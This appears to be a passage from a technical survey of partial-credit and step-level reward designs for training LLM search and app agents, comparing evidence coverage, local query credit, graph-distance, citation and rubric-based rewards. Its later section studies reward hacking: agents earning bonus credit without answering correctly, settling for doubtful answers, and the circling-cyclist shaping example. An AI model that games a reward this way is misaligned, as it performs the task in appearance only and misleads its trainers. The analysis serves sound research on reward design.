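Visible sub-questions would let the grader know what a search agent meant by a name. An agent that has to write "Wilkie Collins" in the slot for the novelist can't earn credit by mentioning him in passing or listing him among several candidates.

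Giving the agent the sub-questions also reveals part of the solution. "Which novel draws on the legends of the Hope Diamond?" is a much easier starting point than the original question because it picks out the useful clue and shows how to use it. Choosing between clues is a large part of the difficulty in long searches, and an agent that always received the sub-questions would get little practice at it. InfoFlow's hints are a compromise, since they reveal only one step, and only after the agent has had five turns to find one itself.

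The prefix rule is also harder to justify for search. Liu and colleagues had annotators check 200 sets of mathematical sub-questions, and in every set the later sub-questions depended on earlier results. The sub-goals of a search question, however, can often be completed in several orders. An agent could identify Collins as a protégé of Dickens, confirm that he defined the sensation novel, and never look up the diamond. If the sub-goal about the diamond came first in the list, this correct rollout would receive nothing under the prefix rule and 1.24 under InfoFlow.

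Agents that act on websites face the same problem. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) generates milestones for each task and uses them to guide the agent while it works and to reward it in training. Its agents sometimes succeeded by valid routes that skipped a milestone, so it treats milestones as estimates of progress, not requirements. It can also generate milestones for new tasks, so its agents don't have to learn to work without them. *HIPIF* (2026) has the agent propose its own sub-goals and penalizes only steps that the environment's feedback clearly shows to be mistakes.

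## Scoring retrieved evidence and crediting the search that found it

A trainer who has recorded a question's supporting passages can score the agent on whether its searches returned them, rather than on the names it wrote. The trainer can also see which search returned each passage and reward that search alone instead of the whole rollout.

Huang and colleagues tested these two choices separately. Using their 14,000 questions with recorded evidence, they trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with three different evidence scores. They tried each score twice, once as a bonus for the whole rollout and once as credit for individual searches.

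### Three ways to score the same search results

Evidence coverage is the share of sub-questions for which the agent has retrieved every required passage:

$$\text{coverage after search } t = \frac{\text{sub-questions with all required passages retrieved by search } t}{\text{all sub-questions}}$$

A retrieved chunk of text counts if it comes from the right paragraph and contains the start of the sub-question's answer. Some sub-questions need two passages, and finding only one earns no credit.

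Coverage with dependencies adds the condition that a sub-question counts only if all the sub-questions it depends on also count. In a chain where C depends on B and B depends on A, an agent that has found evidence only for A and C has a coverage of 2/3. Its coverage with dependencies is 1/3, because C doesn't count until the agent also finds the evidence for B.

Answer match is the simplest of the three. It is 0 until a retrieved document contains the final answer, and 1 from then on. It needs no record of sub-questions or passages, but the answer can appear in a document unrelated to the question.

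The three scores can differ widely on a single search. One agent began the question about the Burmese monarch's father by searching for "Burma monarch 1171-1174 father king dynasty". The results included a passage identifying the monarch as Naratheinkha and another placing Narathu in the Pagan dynasty, but not the recorded passage that says Narathu was Naratheinkha's father. Coverage is therefore 2/3 and coverage with dependencies is 1/3. Answer match would be 1, since the passage about Narathu names the dynasty. A score of 1 seems too generous because the search missed a necessary fact, but 1/3 seems harsh because it found the first and last passages in the chain.

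### Why recall and not F1

Coverage is a form of recall, so useless documents don't lower it. Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) also used recall in *Can David Beat Goliath?*, which introduces DAVID-GRPO, a method for training small agents with few rollouts. Half of their reward is for the final answer, and the other half is the share of a question's supporting documents that appear anywhere in the rollout's search results. They chose recall over an F1-style score because recall doesn't penalize an unsuccessful search while some evidence is still missing.

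For example, suppose a question has two supporting documents and each search returns three new documents. The first search finds one supporting document, the second finds none, and the third finds the other. After each search, recall is 1/2, 1/2 and 1, while F1 is 0.40, 0.25 and 0.36. An agent rewarded on F1 would therefore score higher by stopping after one search with half the evidence. That incentive would be especially harmful for the small models that Han and colleagues train, which tend to give up searching and answer from memory.

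The drawback of rewarding recall is that it doesn't penalize extra searches. A 1.5-billion-parameter agent trained with DAVID-GRPO made 3.05 searches per question on HotpotQA, a set of two-step questions, and found all the supporting documents for 31.6% of the questions. The best of three rival methods, trained with the same small number of rollouts, found them all for 13.8%. Han and colleagues note that only 9.8% of the agent's searches came after it had found all the documents. But on most questions it never found them all, so none of its searches on those questions could have come afterward. These figures imply that the agent made about one unnecessary search per question when it did find all the documents.

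The coverage reward itself seems to have helped. The full method, which restarts promising rollouts just after their last useful search, averaged 22.0% exact match over six benchmarks. Without the restarts, the average was 20.0%. When Han and colleagues also removed the coverage reward, it fell to 16.5%.

### From a running score to a gain for each search

A running score measures how much evidence the agent has accumulated, so crediting a single search requires the change it produced. Huang and colleagues define the gain of search $t$ as the increase over the highest score so far:

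$$e_t = \max\left(0,\ \phi_t - \max_{u<t}\phi_u\right)$$

Here $\phi_t$ is any of the three scores after search $t$, starting from zero. Finding the same passage again adds nothing.

Dependencies can change which search gets credit even if the final score is the same. Suppose an agent finds the evidence for the chain in the order A, C, B.

| Search | Evidence found | Gain in coverage | Gain with dependencies |
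|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | C | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Both columns add up to 1, so a bonus for the whole rollout would be the same under either rule. But credit for individual searches would move from the second search to the third.

### Rewarding the whole rollout or the query

For the whole-rollout bonus, Huang and colleagues add a quarter of the final evidence score to the answer's word-level F1 reward. GRPO then gives every token in the rollout the same advantage, as it does with E-GRPO and InfoFlow.

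For local credit, they leave the reward for the answer alone and add a second term to the advantage of the search query:

$$A_{\text{query token}} = A_{\text{outcome}} + 0.5\,\frac{L}{|Q|}\,z_t$$

The term $z_t$ is the search's gain minus the mean gain, divided by the standard deviation. The mean and standard deviation are computed over searches at the same position in every rollout, so first searches are compared only with first searches. $L$ is the number of tokens in the whole tool call, including its formatting, and $|Q|$ is the number in the query itself. All other tokens keep the outcome advantage.

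Suppose five rollouts all give wrong answers, and only one of them finds any evidence, on its first search. With the whole-rollout bonus, that rollout gets an advantage of 1.79 and the other four get −0.45. (Huang and colleagues divide by $G-1$ in the standard deviation.) Training then reinforces everything in the rollout that found evidence, including its wrong answer. With local credit, the outcome advantage is zero for all five, so the wrong answers are neither reinforced nor discouraged, and only the first queries get an update. If a tool call has 30 tokens and its query has 12, the successful query gets 2.24 and the other four get −0.56.

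Local credit can also outweigh a negative outcome advantage. If another rollout in the group had answered correctly, the rollout with the evidence would have an outcome advantage of −0.45, but its first query would still have a total advantage of 1.79. Training could then encourage a good search in a failed attempt while discouraging the rest of the attempt.

Comparing searches by their position can reward a rollout for finding a fact late. Suppose four rollouts find a fact on their first search and the fifth finds it on its second. At the second search, only the fifth rollout has a gain, so it gets positive credit, while any others that search again and find nothing new get negative credit. The fifth rollout's credit for its second search can cancel the penalty for its first, even though it needed an extra search to find the same fact.

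### What the placement changed

Huang and colleagues trained agents on five rollouts per question, with at most four turns each, and tested them on 3,197 questions from seven ordinary question-answering sets. Training on answers alone gave an average F1 of 51.25% and an exact-match score of 39.22%.

| Evidence score | F1, whole rollout | F1, local | Exact match, whole rollout | Exact match, local |
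|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 | 41.19 | 42.63 |
| Coverage with dependencies | 52.82 | 52.96 | 41.54 | 41.41 |
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 | 41.29 | 41.82 |

All six versions beat outcome-only training. Local coverage did best, raising F1 from 46.26% to 51.07% on multi-step questions but only from 56.65% to 57.88% on single-step questions.

The comparison between placements is less decisive. Local credit has the higher F1 for all three scores, but with dependencies the difference is 0.14 points, and on exact match it reverses. The standard error of a difference in exact match would be about 1.2 points if the agents' results were independent, and is probably somewhat less because they answered the same questions. Given that error, local coverage is clearly better than outcome-only training but not clearly better than whole-rollout coverage.

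Huang and colleagues also report no repeated runs, and their data suggest that scores could vary widely between runs. The two kinds of coverage differed at any point in only 310 (4%) of 7,680 sampled training rollouts, yet the agents trained on them with local credit ended up 1.38 points of F1 apart. They take this as evidence that dependencies make local credit less useful. Those few rollouts may have mattered a great deal, but it is at least as likely that two runs with nearly identical rewards can differ by more than a point. Using the seven test sets to guide development may also make their best result look slightly better than it is.

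### Shuffled credit and tied groups

If local credit works because it rewards the right search, giving the same credit to the wrong searches should remove the benefit. Huang and colleagues tested this by shuffling credits among rollouts of the same question at the same search position. This kept the total credit the same, but a query's share no longer depended on what it retrieved.

Shuffling the credits lowered F1 from 54.34% to 52.22% for coverage and from 53.51% to 50.39% for answer match. These drops are larger than the differences between placements and occur with both scores, so they are better evidence that matching credit to its search matters. Shuffled coverage still scored about a point above outcome-only training, while shuffled answer match scored about a point below. A random shuffle leaves one credit in its original place on average, which may explain some of coverage's remaining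 benefit. The rest could again be variation between runs.

Huang and colleagues also tested the usual argument for partial credit, that it provides a signal when every answer in a group is wrong. They trained one agent with local credit only in groups whose answers all had the same score, and another with local credit only in the remaining groups.

| Where local coverage credit applies | F1 (%) |
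|---|---|
| Nowhere (outcome only) | 51.25 |
| Groups with tied answer scores | 52.07 |
| Groups with different answer scores | 54.02 |
| All groups | 54.34 |

Most of the gain came from groups where the outcome reward already gave a signal. In those groups, local credit can distinguish good searches from bad ones within each rollout, which the outcome reward can't do.

The tied groups also provided little signal for local credit. In a sample of 768 groups from short training runs, 183 had an answer score of zero in every rollout. Coverage with dependencies differed between rollouts in only 35 of these (19%). In the rest, every rollout had found the same share of the evidence, presumably none in many cases.

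This result may not carry over to harder questions. The agents here averaged about 2.5 searches per question, and word-level F1 separates many answers that a right-or-wrong reward would score the same. When almost every group contains only wrong answers, as can happen with a small model on BrowseComp, most of the training signal has to come from these tied groups.

### More evidence, but no better use of it

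Huang and colleagues compared the agent trained with local coverage to the outcome-only agent on 1,200 questions with recorded evidence. Average coverage rose from 27.5% to 32.0%. The number of questions where the agent found no evidence fell from 616 to 551, and the number where it found all the evidence rose from 142 to 167. The agent made only slightly more searches, 2.55 per question instead of 2.45, so most of the improvement came from better queries.

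When the two agents had found the same share of the evidence, though, their answers were about equally good. Huang and colleagues conclude that local credit mainly helped the agent find evidence rather than use it. That fits the design, since the extra credit goes only to query tokens. The conclusion is tentative because the two agents may have found the same share on different questions.

Some of the extra coverage was also unnecessary. On the question about Robert A. Rosenstone, the agent trained on coverage had the answer after one search, while the outcome-only agent took three. The coverage-trained agent then searched again and found the second recorded passage, which raised its coverage from 1/2 to 1 but only repeated the university.

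### A comparison with repeated runs

Better evidence on placement comes from agents that operate apps. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on AppWorld, a test environment where success depends on automatic checks of the apps' final state. They run the same checks after every turn and use the share that pass to measure progress.

In the worked example, a user wants a wake-up alarm moved to 06:00 and two other alarms, Gym and Work, turned off. The task has three checks, and the example compares three rollouts. Rollout A reads the list of alarms and declares the task complete. B changes the time and turns off Gym but leaves Work on. C makes all three changes. The outcome rewards are 0, 0 and 1, so B scores no better than A despite making two of the three changes.

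Ma and colleagues first add half of the final progress to the outcome, which gives scores of 0, 0.33 and 1.5 and advantages of −0.78, −0.35 and 1.13. This is the whole-rollout placement, and it already separates A from B. They then add a term for each turn, based on the reward still to come:

$$G_t = R + 0.5\,(\Phi_T - \Phi_{t-1})$$

$R$ is the outcome reward, $\Phi_T$ is the final progress and $\Phi_{t-1}$ is the progress before the turn. After subtracting the average of $G_t$ over all turns in the group, they get these total advantages:

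| Turn | Rollout A | Rollout B | Rollout C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.44 (reads list) | −0.69 (reads list) | 1.96 (reads list) |
| 2 | −1.44 (declares completion) | −0.69 (changes time) | 1.96 (changes time) |
| 3 | | −0.85 (turns off Gym) | 1.80 (turns off Gym) |
| 4 | | −1.02 (declares completion) | 1.63 (turns off Work) |
| 5 | | | 1.46 (declares completion) |

In B, the mistaken declaration gets the lowest value, and the useful turns before it get milder penalties. Reading the list passes no checks, but it gets as much credit as changing the time because all the progress comes after it. Huang and colleagues' rule would give no such credit to a search that finds nothing itself but leads to a good query later. The disadvantage of counting later progress is that a pointless first turn in B would get the same credit as reading the list.

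Ma and colleagues trained each version three times at three model sizes. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on the standard test set, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Reward | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 66.3 ± 1.3 | 72.8 ± 1.0 | 75.0 ± 0.6 |
| Progress added to the whole rollout | 65.4 ± 4.1 | 74.8 ± 2.5 | 76.4 ± 1.4 |
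| Progress also credited to each turn | 71.5 ± 0.5 | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 78.7 ± 0.9 |

Crediting each turn did better than the whole-rollout bonus at every size and on a harder test set with unfamiliar apps. The whole-rollout bonus didn't reliably beat outcome rewards. Standard deviations were as high as four points, so a one-point difference between single runs can mean little.

Search differs from these tasks in two ways that could affect the result. A check on an app's state directly measures part of what the user asked for, whereas a retrieved passage is only a step toward an answer. An agent can also undo its progress in an app by changing the wrong setting, but a retrieved passage stays retrieved. Still, the comparison holds the measure of progress fixed while changing where the credit goes, and its result agrees with what Huang and colleagues found for coverage.

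### Credit by distance from the answer

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory Rewards*, score each entity by how close it is to the answer. They build a graph of the entities and relations behind each training question. If the shortest path from entity $v$ to the answer has $d(v)$ links, its score is

$$c(v) = 2^{-d(v)}$$

If the question is "In which city was the director of *Inception* born?", the answer, London, scores 1 and Christopher Nolan scores 1/2. A step earns an entity's score when it first retrieves the entity, and a later step earns the same score when the agent first mentions that entity in its thoughts. The second reward is meant to encourage the agent to use what it finds.

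Liu and colleagues standardize these step rewards within each rollout, limit the results $g_t$ to between −1 and 1, and combine them with the outcome advantage $A$:

$$A_t = A + 0.5\,|A|\,g_t$$

A step's advantage is therefore always between 0.5 and 1.5 times the rollout's advantage $A$, with the same sign. When all the answers in a group are wrong, $A$ is zero, so the graph has no effect.

The scoring gives more credit to later steps. Suppose a correct rollout makes four searches that find entities three, two, one and zero links from the answer. Based on retrieval alone, their scores are 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The first search then gets about half the outcome advantage and the last gets one and a half times the outcome advantage, even though the first may have been the hardest to get right.

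Closeness to the answer predicts success. The step score had a correlation of 0.33 with a correct final answer, compared with at most 0.16 for the share of waypoints in Wu and colleagues' self-play experiment. Much of that correlation could arise because the graph includes the answer itself. By the sixth step, correct rollouts had come within 0.18 links of the answer on average, so most of them had already seen it.

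The results depend heavily on the size of the model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | 8B, GRPO | 8B, graph distance | 30B, GRPO | 30B, graph distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 51.5 | 52.4 | 62.1 | 70.9 |
| BrowseComp | 4.3 | 4.9 | 14.9 | 42.8 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 19.7 | 22.2 | 33.2 | 45.7 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 20.0 | 22.0 | 67.0 | 75.0 |

The gains for the 8-billion-parameter model are small enough to be due to chance. The 30-billion-parameter model's BrowseComp score almost triples, a far larger gain than any other reward described so far has achieved. It is hard to see how reweighting the steps within a rollout could do that when GRPO itself had improved the same model by only one point. Liu and colleagues tested individual components only on the smaller model, so those tests don't explain the jump. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

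The smaller model's results also show how much the method depends on an accurate graph. Deleting 10% of the graph's entities lowered the model's BrowseComp-ZH score from 22.2% to 19.4%, just below GRPO's, and deleting 30% lowered it to 17.9%. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as stable under moderate errors.

### Tracing a citation back to its search

*STAMP* rewards only evidence that the agent cites in its final answer. A language model checks whether each cited page supports one of the question's hidden entities or a relation between two of them. Each supported item is worth 0.03, divided equally if several cited pages support it. The credit goes to the step that first exposed the page's address, usually a search, not a later step that opened the page. Each step's credit is capped at 0.10.

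A step's credit $c$ then rescales the outcome advantage:

$$A_t = A\,(1 + \text{sign}(A)\,c)$$

In a correct rollout with an advantage of 1.73, a search that exposed evidence for two items gets $1.73 \times 1.06 \approx 1.83$. In a near-miss with an advantage of −0.58, the same search gets $-0.58 \times 0.94 \approx -0.55$. Credit never changes the sign of the advantage, so training still discourages a good search in a failed rollout, though slightly less. As with graph distance, credit has no effect in a group where every rollout is wrong.

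This caution keeps the agent from learning to collect evidence at the expense of answering. Unlike Huang and colleagues' rule, however, it cannot reinforce good searches in failed rollouts. The loss may be modest, since *STAMP* finds that only 7.0% of steps in incorrect rollouts expose useful evidence, compared with 16.5% in correct ones.

On a 30-billion-parameter model, the method raised GRPO's scores from 18.9% to 20.9% on BrowseComp, from 30.8% to 36.3% on BrowseComp-ZH and from 70.0% to 73.0% on xbench-DeepSearch. Adding it to E-GRPO's entity reward helped less, with gains of 1.1, 1.7 and 0 points on the same benchmarks. E-GRPO on its own scored below plain GRPO on all three benchmarks in this setup, which is the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found.

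The gains over GRPO look large for a method that changes advantages by at most 10%, and only on about one step in nine. The sensitivity tests add to the doubt. Lowering the cap from 0.10 to 0.05 cut the BrowseComp score from 20.9% to 17.9%, which is below plain GRPO's 18.9%. A lower cap brings the method closer to plain GRPO, so the score should have stayed between 18.9% and 20.9%. Raising the cap to 0.15 gave 16.3%. Either the method works only in a very narrow range of caps, or scores vary between runs by at least as much as the reported BrowseComp gain.

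The quality of the evidence check seems to matter more than these settings. The BrowseComp score dropped to 15.6% when the check used literal string matching instead of the language model. String matching can't verify a relation between two entities.

### Credit for long reports

A research report has no single correct answer to match and no graph leading to one, but it often has a rubric, a list of requirements that a good report should meet. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rubric to grade the finished report and to credit the steps that gathered its evidence.

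For each requirement, the method keeps a history of the supporting points the agent has already found. When the agent opens a page, a language model compares it with that history. The page earns 0 for a requirement if it adds nothing, 0.2 if it adds partial support and 0.5 if it adds valuable new evidence. If two pages report the same statistic, only the first one the agent opens gets credit for it.

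A search gets the credit of the pages it led the agent to open, plus 0.1 for each requirement supported by a snippet from a page the agent didn't open. Each step's total is capped at 1. Zhu and colleagues standardize these credits over all the research steps in a group and add them to the outcome advantage. Unlike *STAMP*'s rescaling, this addition can reverse the advantage's sign, so a useful search can be reinforced even if the report was poor. The report's tokens get only the outcome advantage.

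With an 8-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 61.7 out of 100 on four report-writing benchmarks, against 58.2 for GRPO with the same training data and outcome reward. Zhu and colleagues then changed one part at a time:

| Credit for research steps | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 58.2 |
| Opened pages only | 59.7 |
| Opened pages and the searches that led to them | 60.4 |
| Opened pages, searches and unopened snippets | 61.7 |
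| The same, with discounted credit for earlier steps | 59.9 |

Crediting the searches as well as the pages accounts for more than half of the improvement. The last row passes some of each step's credit back to the steps before it, reduced by 5% per step, which made the agent worse. A 5% discount also lowered Ma and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter agent from 78.2% to 68.2%. They traced the drop to a preference for short rollouts. With a discount, each extra turn reduces the credit of all the turns before it, so the agent learns to finish early and fails tasks that need more steps.

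Removing the history of earlier evidence lowered the average on three of the benchmarks by 3.0 points, almost as much as the 3.5 points lost by removing step credit altogether. Rewarding a page for supporting a requirement evidently helps little if the agent can earn the same reward again with another page that repeats the same evidence.

The outcome reward was still necessary for the research steps. When those steps received only evidence credit and the outcome advantage applied only to the report, the average on the same three benchmarks fell by 2.3 points.

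By Zhu and colleagues' own credit measure, the trained agent gathers evidence faster than the GRPO agent but doesn't end up with more of it. It was ahead through the first ten research steps, and the GRPO agent had slightly overtaken it by the twelfth. But with at most eight research steps, the trained agent's reports scored 67.7 on the validation rubrics, higher than the GRPO agent's best score of 66.4, which came with a limit of twelve.

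## How partial credit changes what the agent is rewarded for

Trainers add partial credit to help an agent reach correct answers, but the agent can also earn it without answering correctly. The published reward formulas show when that would earn the agent more reward. The break-even rates and example groups below are original calculations from those formulas, not results from the papers.

### When coverage pays better than answering

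E-GRPO gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and at most 0.3 for a wrong one. Suppose one policy never answers correctly but always gets the full 0.3, while another answers correctly with probability $p$ and gets nothing when it fails. The second policy's expected reward is $p$, so the first has a higher expected reward whenever $p$ is below 0.3, even though its answers are always wrong.

Failures usually earn something, though. Let $a$ be the average reward of the policy that is never right. Let $r$ and $b$ be the other policy's average rewards for correct and wrong answers. The two policies earn the same when $pr + (1-p)b = a$, so the break-even success rate is

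$$p^* = \frac{a-b}{r-b}$$

If the second policy's failures earn 0.15 on average, the break-even rate under E-GRPO falls from 30% to 17.6%.

Under InfoFlow, if success requires finding every sub-goal, a correct rollout earns 1.3 and the break-even rate is 0.3/1.3, or about 23%. If correct rollouts skip the sub-goals, they earn only 1 and the break-even rate is 30% again. The table applies the formula to four rewards, assuming that correct rollouts have full coverage and that the second policy's failures earn nothing.

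| Reward | Wrong answer, full coverage | Correct answer, full coverage | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-GRPO | 0.30 | 1.00 | 30% |
| InfoFlow | 0.30 | 1.30 | 23% |
| Huang and colleagues, whole-rollout bonus | 0.25 | 1.25 | 20% |
| DAVID-GRPO | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |

Under DAVID-GRPO, a correct answer from memory earns 0.5, the same as a wrong answer given after finding all the evidence. Rewarding them equally may be acceptable in a method meant to stop small models from skipping the search.

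Under all four rewards, an agent that finds everything and always answers correctly still gets the highest reward. The ranking can reverse only among agents that often fail, but those are the agents partial credit is meant to help.

The reversal also requires coverage and accuracy to conflict. Finding the right entities usually helps an agent answer correctly, so the two tend to rise together. They can conflict when the agent decides whether to stop. Suppose it has mentioned every listed entity and has a candidate answer with a 20% chance of being right. It can answer now or keep searching, which leads to the correct answer with probability $q$ and otherwise exhausts the budget for a reward of 0.

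Partial credit makes settling for a doubtful answer more attractive. With an outcome reward, searching is worthwhile if $q$ is above 20%. Under E-GRPO, answering now is worth $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.44$, so $q$ has to be above 44%. Under InfoFlow, answering now is worth 0.5 and a later success is worth 1.3, so the threshold is about 38% if running out of budget also earns nothing.

This might be one reason why Zhao and colleagues' E-GRPO agent made fewer tool calls than their GRPO agent, although they attribute this to more direct searching. The effect is probably weaker than the thresholds suggest. E-GRPO training skips the tokens of rollouts that exceed the budget, so it can only reinforce rollouts that stopped in time, not directly discourage the decision to continue.

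E-GRPO's incentive also shrinks as the agent improves. The bonus goes only to wrong answers, so at accuracy $p$ it can contribute at most $0.3(1-p)$ to the expected reward, which is 0.27 at 10% accuracy and 0.03 at 90%. InfoFlow's bonus can contribute up to 0.3 at any accuracy.

### How GRPO cancels the weight

Cutting the maximum bonus from 0.3 to 0.03 would lower E-GRPO's break-even rate to 3%. But GRPO doesn't quite maximise expected reward. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that dividing by each group's standard deviation gives questions different weights depending on the sampled answers, and cancels any factor that multiplies all the rewards in a group.

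In an all-wrong group, the weight $\alpha$ is such a factor. If $g_i$ is rollout $i$'s match rate, its reward is $\alpha g_i$ and its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{\alpha g_i - \alpha\,\text{mean}(g)}{\alpha\,\text{std}(g)} = \frac{g_i - \text{mean}(g)}{\text{std}(g)}$$

Normalised match rates of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 give the same advantages as before, 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, whether the weight is 0.3 or 0.003. The best wrong rollout's advantage of 1.51 is almost as large as the 1.73 that the only correct rollout in a group of four gets.

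The same holds for whole groups, because standardisation makes the squared advantages in a group add up to the number of rollouts whenever the rewards differ. By this measure, a group whose rewards differ only because the agents wrote different names counts as much as a group that separates right answers from wrong ones. On questions as hard as BrowseComp, at least 63% of the groups of eight from Zhao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model would have contained only wrong answers before reinforcement learning. Name matching could then supply most of the training signal at any positive weight.

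Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation would restore the weight. At a weight of 0.3, the best wrong rollout in the example would get 0.19 and the lone correct one 0.75, a ratio of about one to four. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO, which makes this change and follows raw accuracy when answers are scored only as right or wrong. However, rare successes lose the extra emphasis that GRPO gives them.

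Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the cancellation on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The agents received a reward of 10 for completing a task and a small bonus when their predictions of the next observation became more accurate. Wang tried bonus weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The advantages reached about 7 to 9 in all three runs, with no trend across the weights, and every agent ended with a success rate of 0% or 1%. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of training without the bonus.

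Those advantages are much larger than 1.73 because Wang's software standardises over all the steps in a group, up to about 200, instead of over four rollouts. Because of the cancellation, a trainer can't make a bad bonus safe by making it small. The cancellation doesn't make every bonus harmful, since Zhao and colleagues' agents also trained with the division and improved.

Wang notes that the cancellation requires the bonus to dominate any other differences within the group, such as penalties for invalid actions. The bonus's spread must also be much larger than the constant that prevents division by zero, which was one millionth in these experiments. A word-level F1 reward for the answer would also weaken the cancellation, because wrong answers could then receive different rewards.

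### When a near-miss gets a positive advantage

The weight still matters in groups that contain a correct answer. Zhao and colleagues got different scores at weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and these differences must therefore come from those groups or from variation between runs.

The near-miss in the earlier group of four had an advantage of −0.06. Whether such an advantage becomes positive depends on the rest of the group. Suppose $k$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, $m$ are near-misses with full partial credit, and the others earn nothing. A near-miss is above the group's mean when

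$$\alpha > \frac{k}{G-m}$$

With one correct answer and one near-miss, the threshold weight above which the near-miss gets a positive advantage is 1/3 in a group of four and 1/7 in a group of eight, the size that Zhao and colleagues used. In the group of eight, the near-miss has an advantage of −0.38 with no bonus, −0.11 at a weight of 0.1 and +0.41 at 0.3, so at 0.3 training makes its wrong answer more likely. More near-misses raise the threshold, which reaches 1/3 when five of the eight answers are near-misses.

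Dividing match rates by the group's best rate can push a rollout over this threshold even when it has found very little. Suppose a question has ten listed entities, and one of eight rollouts answers correctly without mentioning any of them. Another answers incorrectly after mentioning one, and the other six mention none. The wrong rollout's match rate of one in ten is the best in the group, so it gets the full 0.3 and an advantage of +0.41. Without the division, it would get 0.03 and an advantage of −0.30.

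### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Researchers ran into misleading bonuses long before language-model agents. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes an account of a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist earned rewards for riding towards a goal but lost nothing for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

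Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. For a search agent, the state would be the question and everything in the rollout so far, and the potential could be the share of listed entities that the agent has named. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it earns

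$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

in addition to the ordinary reward. The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the value of later rewards, and setting it to 1 means no discount. The theorem is that every policy that is optimal with the bonus is also optimal without it, and vice versa. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any other form of added reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

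The proof rests on a cancellation. Over a rollout of $N$ steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Riding in a circle now brings no extra reward, because the cyclist loses as much moving away from the goal as it gains moving toward it. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every rollout of a question, so it doesn't affect how policies rank.

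The final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ can change which behavior earns the most reward. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. One gives a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no task reward and has a potential of 1,000. With no discount and a starting potential of 0, the agent receives a total of 110 at the first exit and 1,000 at the second, so it learns to take the second. The paper's solution is to set the potential to zero wherever a rollout ends.

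A valid potential can be based on sub-goals. In another of the 1999 experiments that Klassen describes, an agent had to collect numbered flags on a grid in order and then reach a goal, and the potential was based on how many flags it had collected. Every completed attempt ended in the same place because the agent could finish only at the goal. A search agent can end its attempt at any point by answering, and different attempts end with different coverage.

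### The bonus left at the end

In the near-miss on the *Revenant* question, with a potential of 0.3 times the share of listed entities named and no discount, the agent receives 0.15 for naming DiCaprio and another 0.15 for naming *Titanic*. It then answers incorrectly. If the final potential is zero, as Grześ requires, the agent loses 0.3 at that last step, and its total bonus is zero, the same as in a rollout where it named neither.

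A trainer who instead rewards the match rate at the end leaves out the final deduction. InfoFlow's reward is exactly the outcome plus the potential that wasn't deducted, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Nor does the theorem cover the whole-rollout coverage bonus or Ma and colleagues' credit for each turn, which also keeps the final progress.

E-GRPO is further from meeting the theorem's conditions. Its bonus isn't a fixed function of the agent's state, because it normalises match rates within each group. The same text can receive 0.3 in one group and 0.1 in another.

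These bonuses are smaller than the reward for a correct answer, so an answer that is certain to be correct always earns more than a wrong one. They therefore don't cause a reversal as blatant as the one in Grześ's example. The problem arises when success is uncertain, as in the break-even calculations. Giving the bonus only for correct answers would remove that particular problem, because a policy that is never right would earn nothing.

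Rewarding each entity only once stops an agent from collecting the same bonus repeatedly, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time milestone bonus can still change which rollouts the reward favours.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) overlooks the final term when it claims that its bonus for reasoning quality leaves the best policy unchanged, because the bonus is a difference of potentials. The differences add up to the bonus for the finished response, which varies between responses.

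A whole-rollout bonus has no effect under GRPO if the final potential is zero, because it then adds the same total to every rollout of a question and leaves the advantages exactly as they were under the outcome reward. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes the same problem in tasks that reward only reaching a goal, where all failed attempts end up with equal returns. It deliberately gives up the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy, in exchange for faster learning. E-GRPO and InfoFlow do the same.

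The theorem has more practical value for algorithms that estimate how good each state or action is. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews a result showing that, in Q-learning with a table of values, adding a potential-based bonus is equivalent to starting the estimates at the potential. A good potential therefore gives the learner more useful starting estimates. GRPO keeps no such estimates, so it can't benefit in this way.

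### Estimating a fact's value from the group's answers

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) proposes a reward that needs no list of entities and claims that this reward leaves the best policy unchanged. In its system, FactAgent, the agent can search, answer, or use an "assert" action to save facts such as "Titanic – directed by – James Cameron" in a store. Each new search result replaces the previous one in the prompt, so the agent has to save any facts it will need later.

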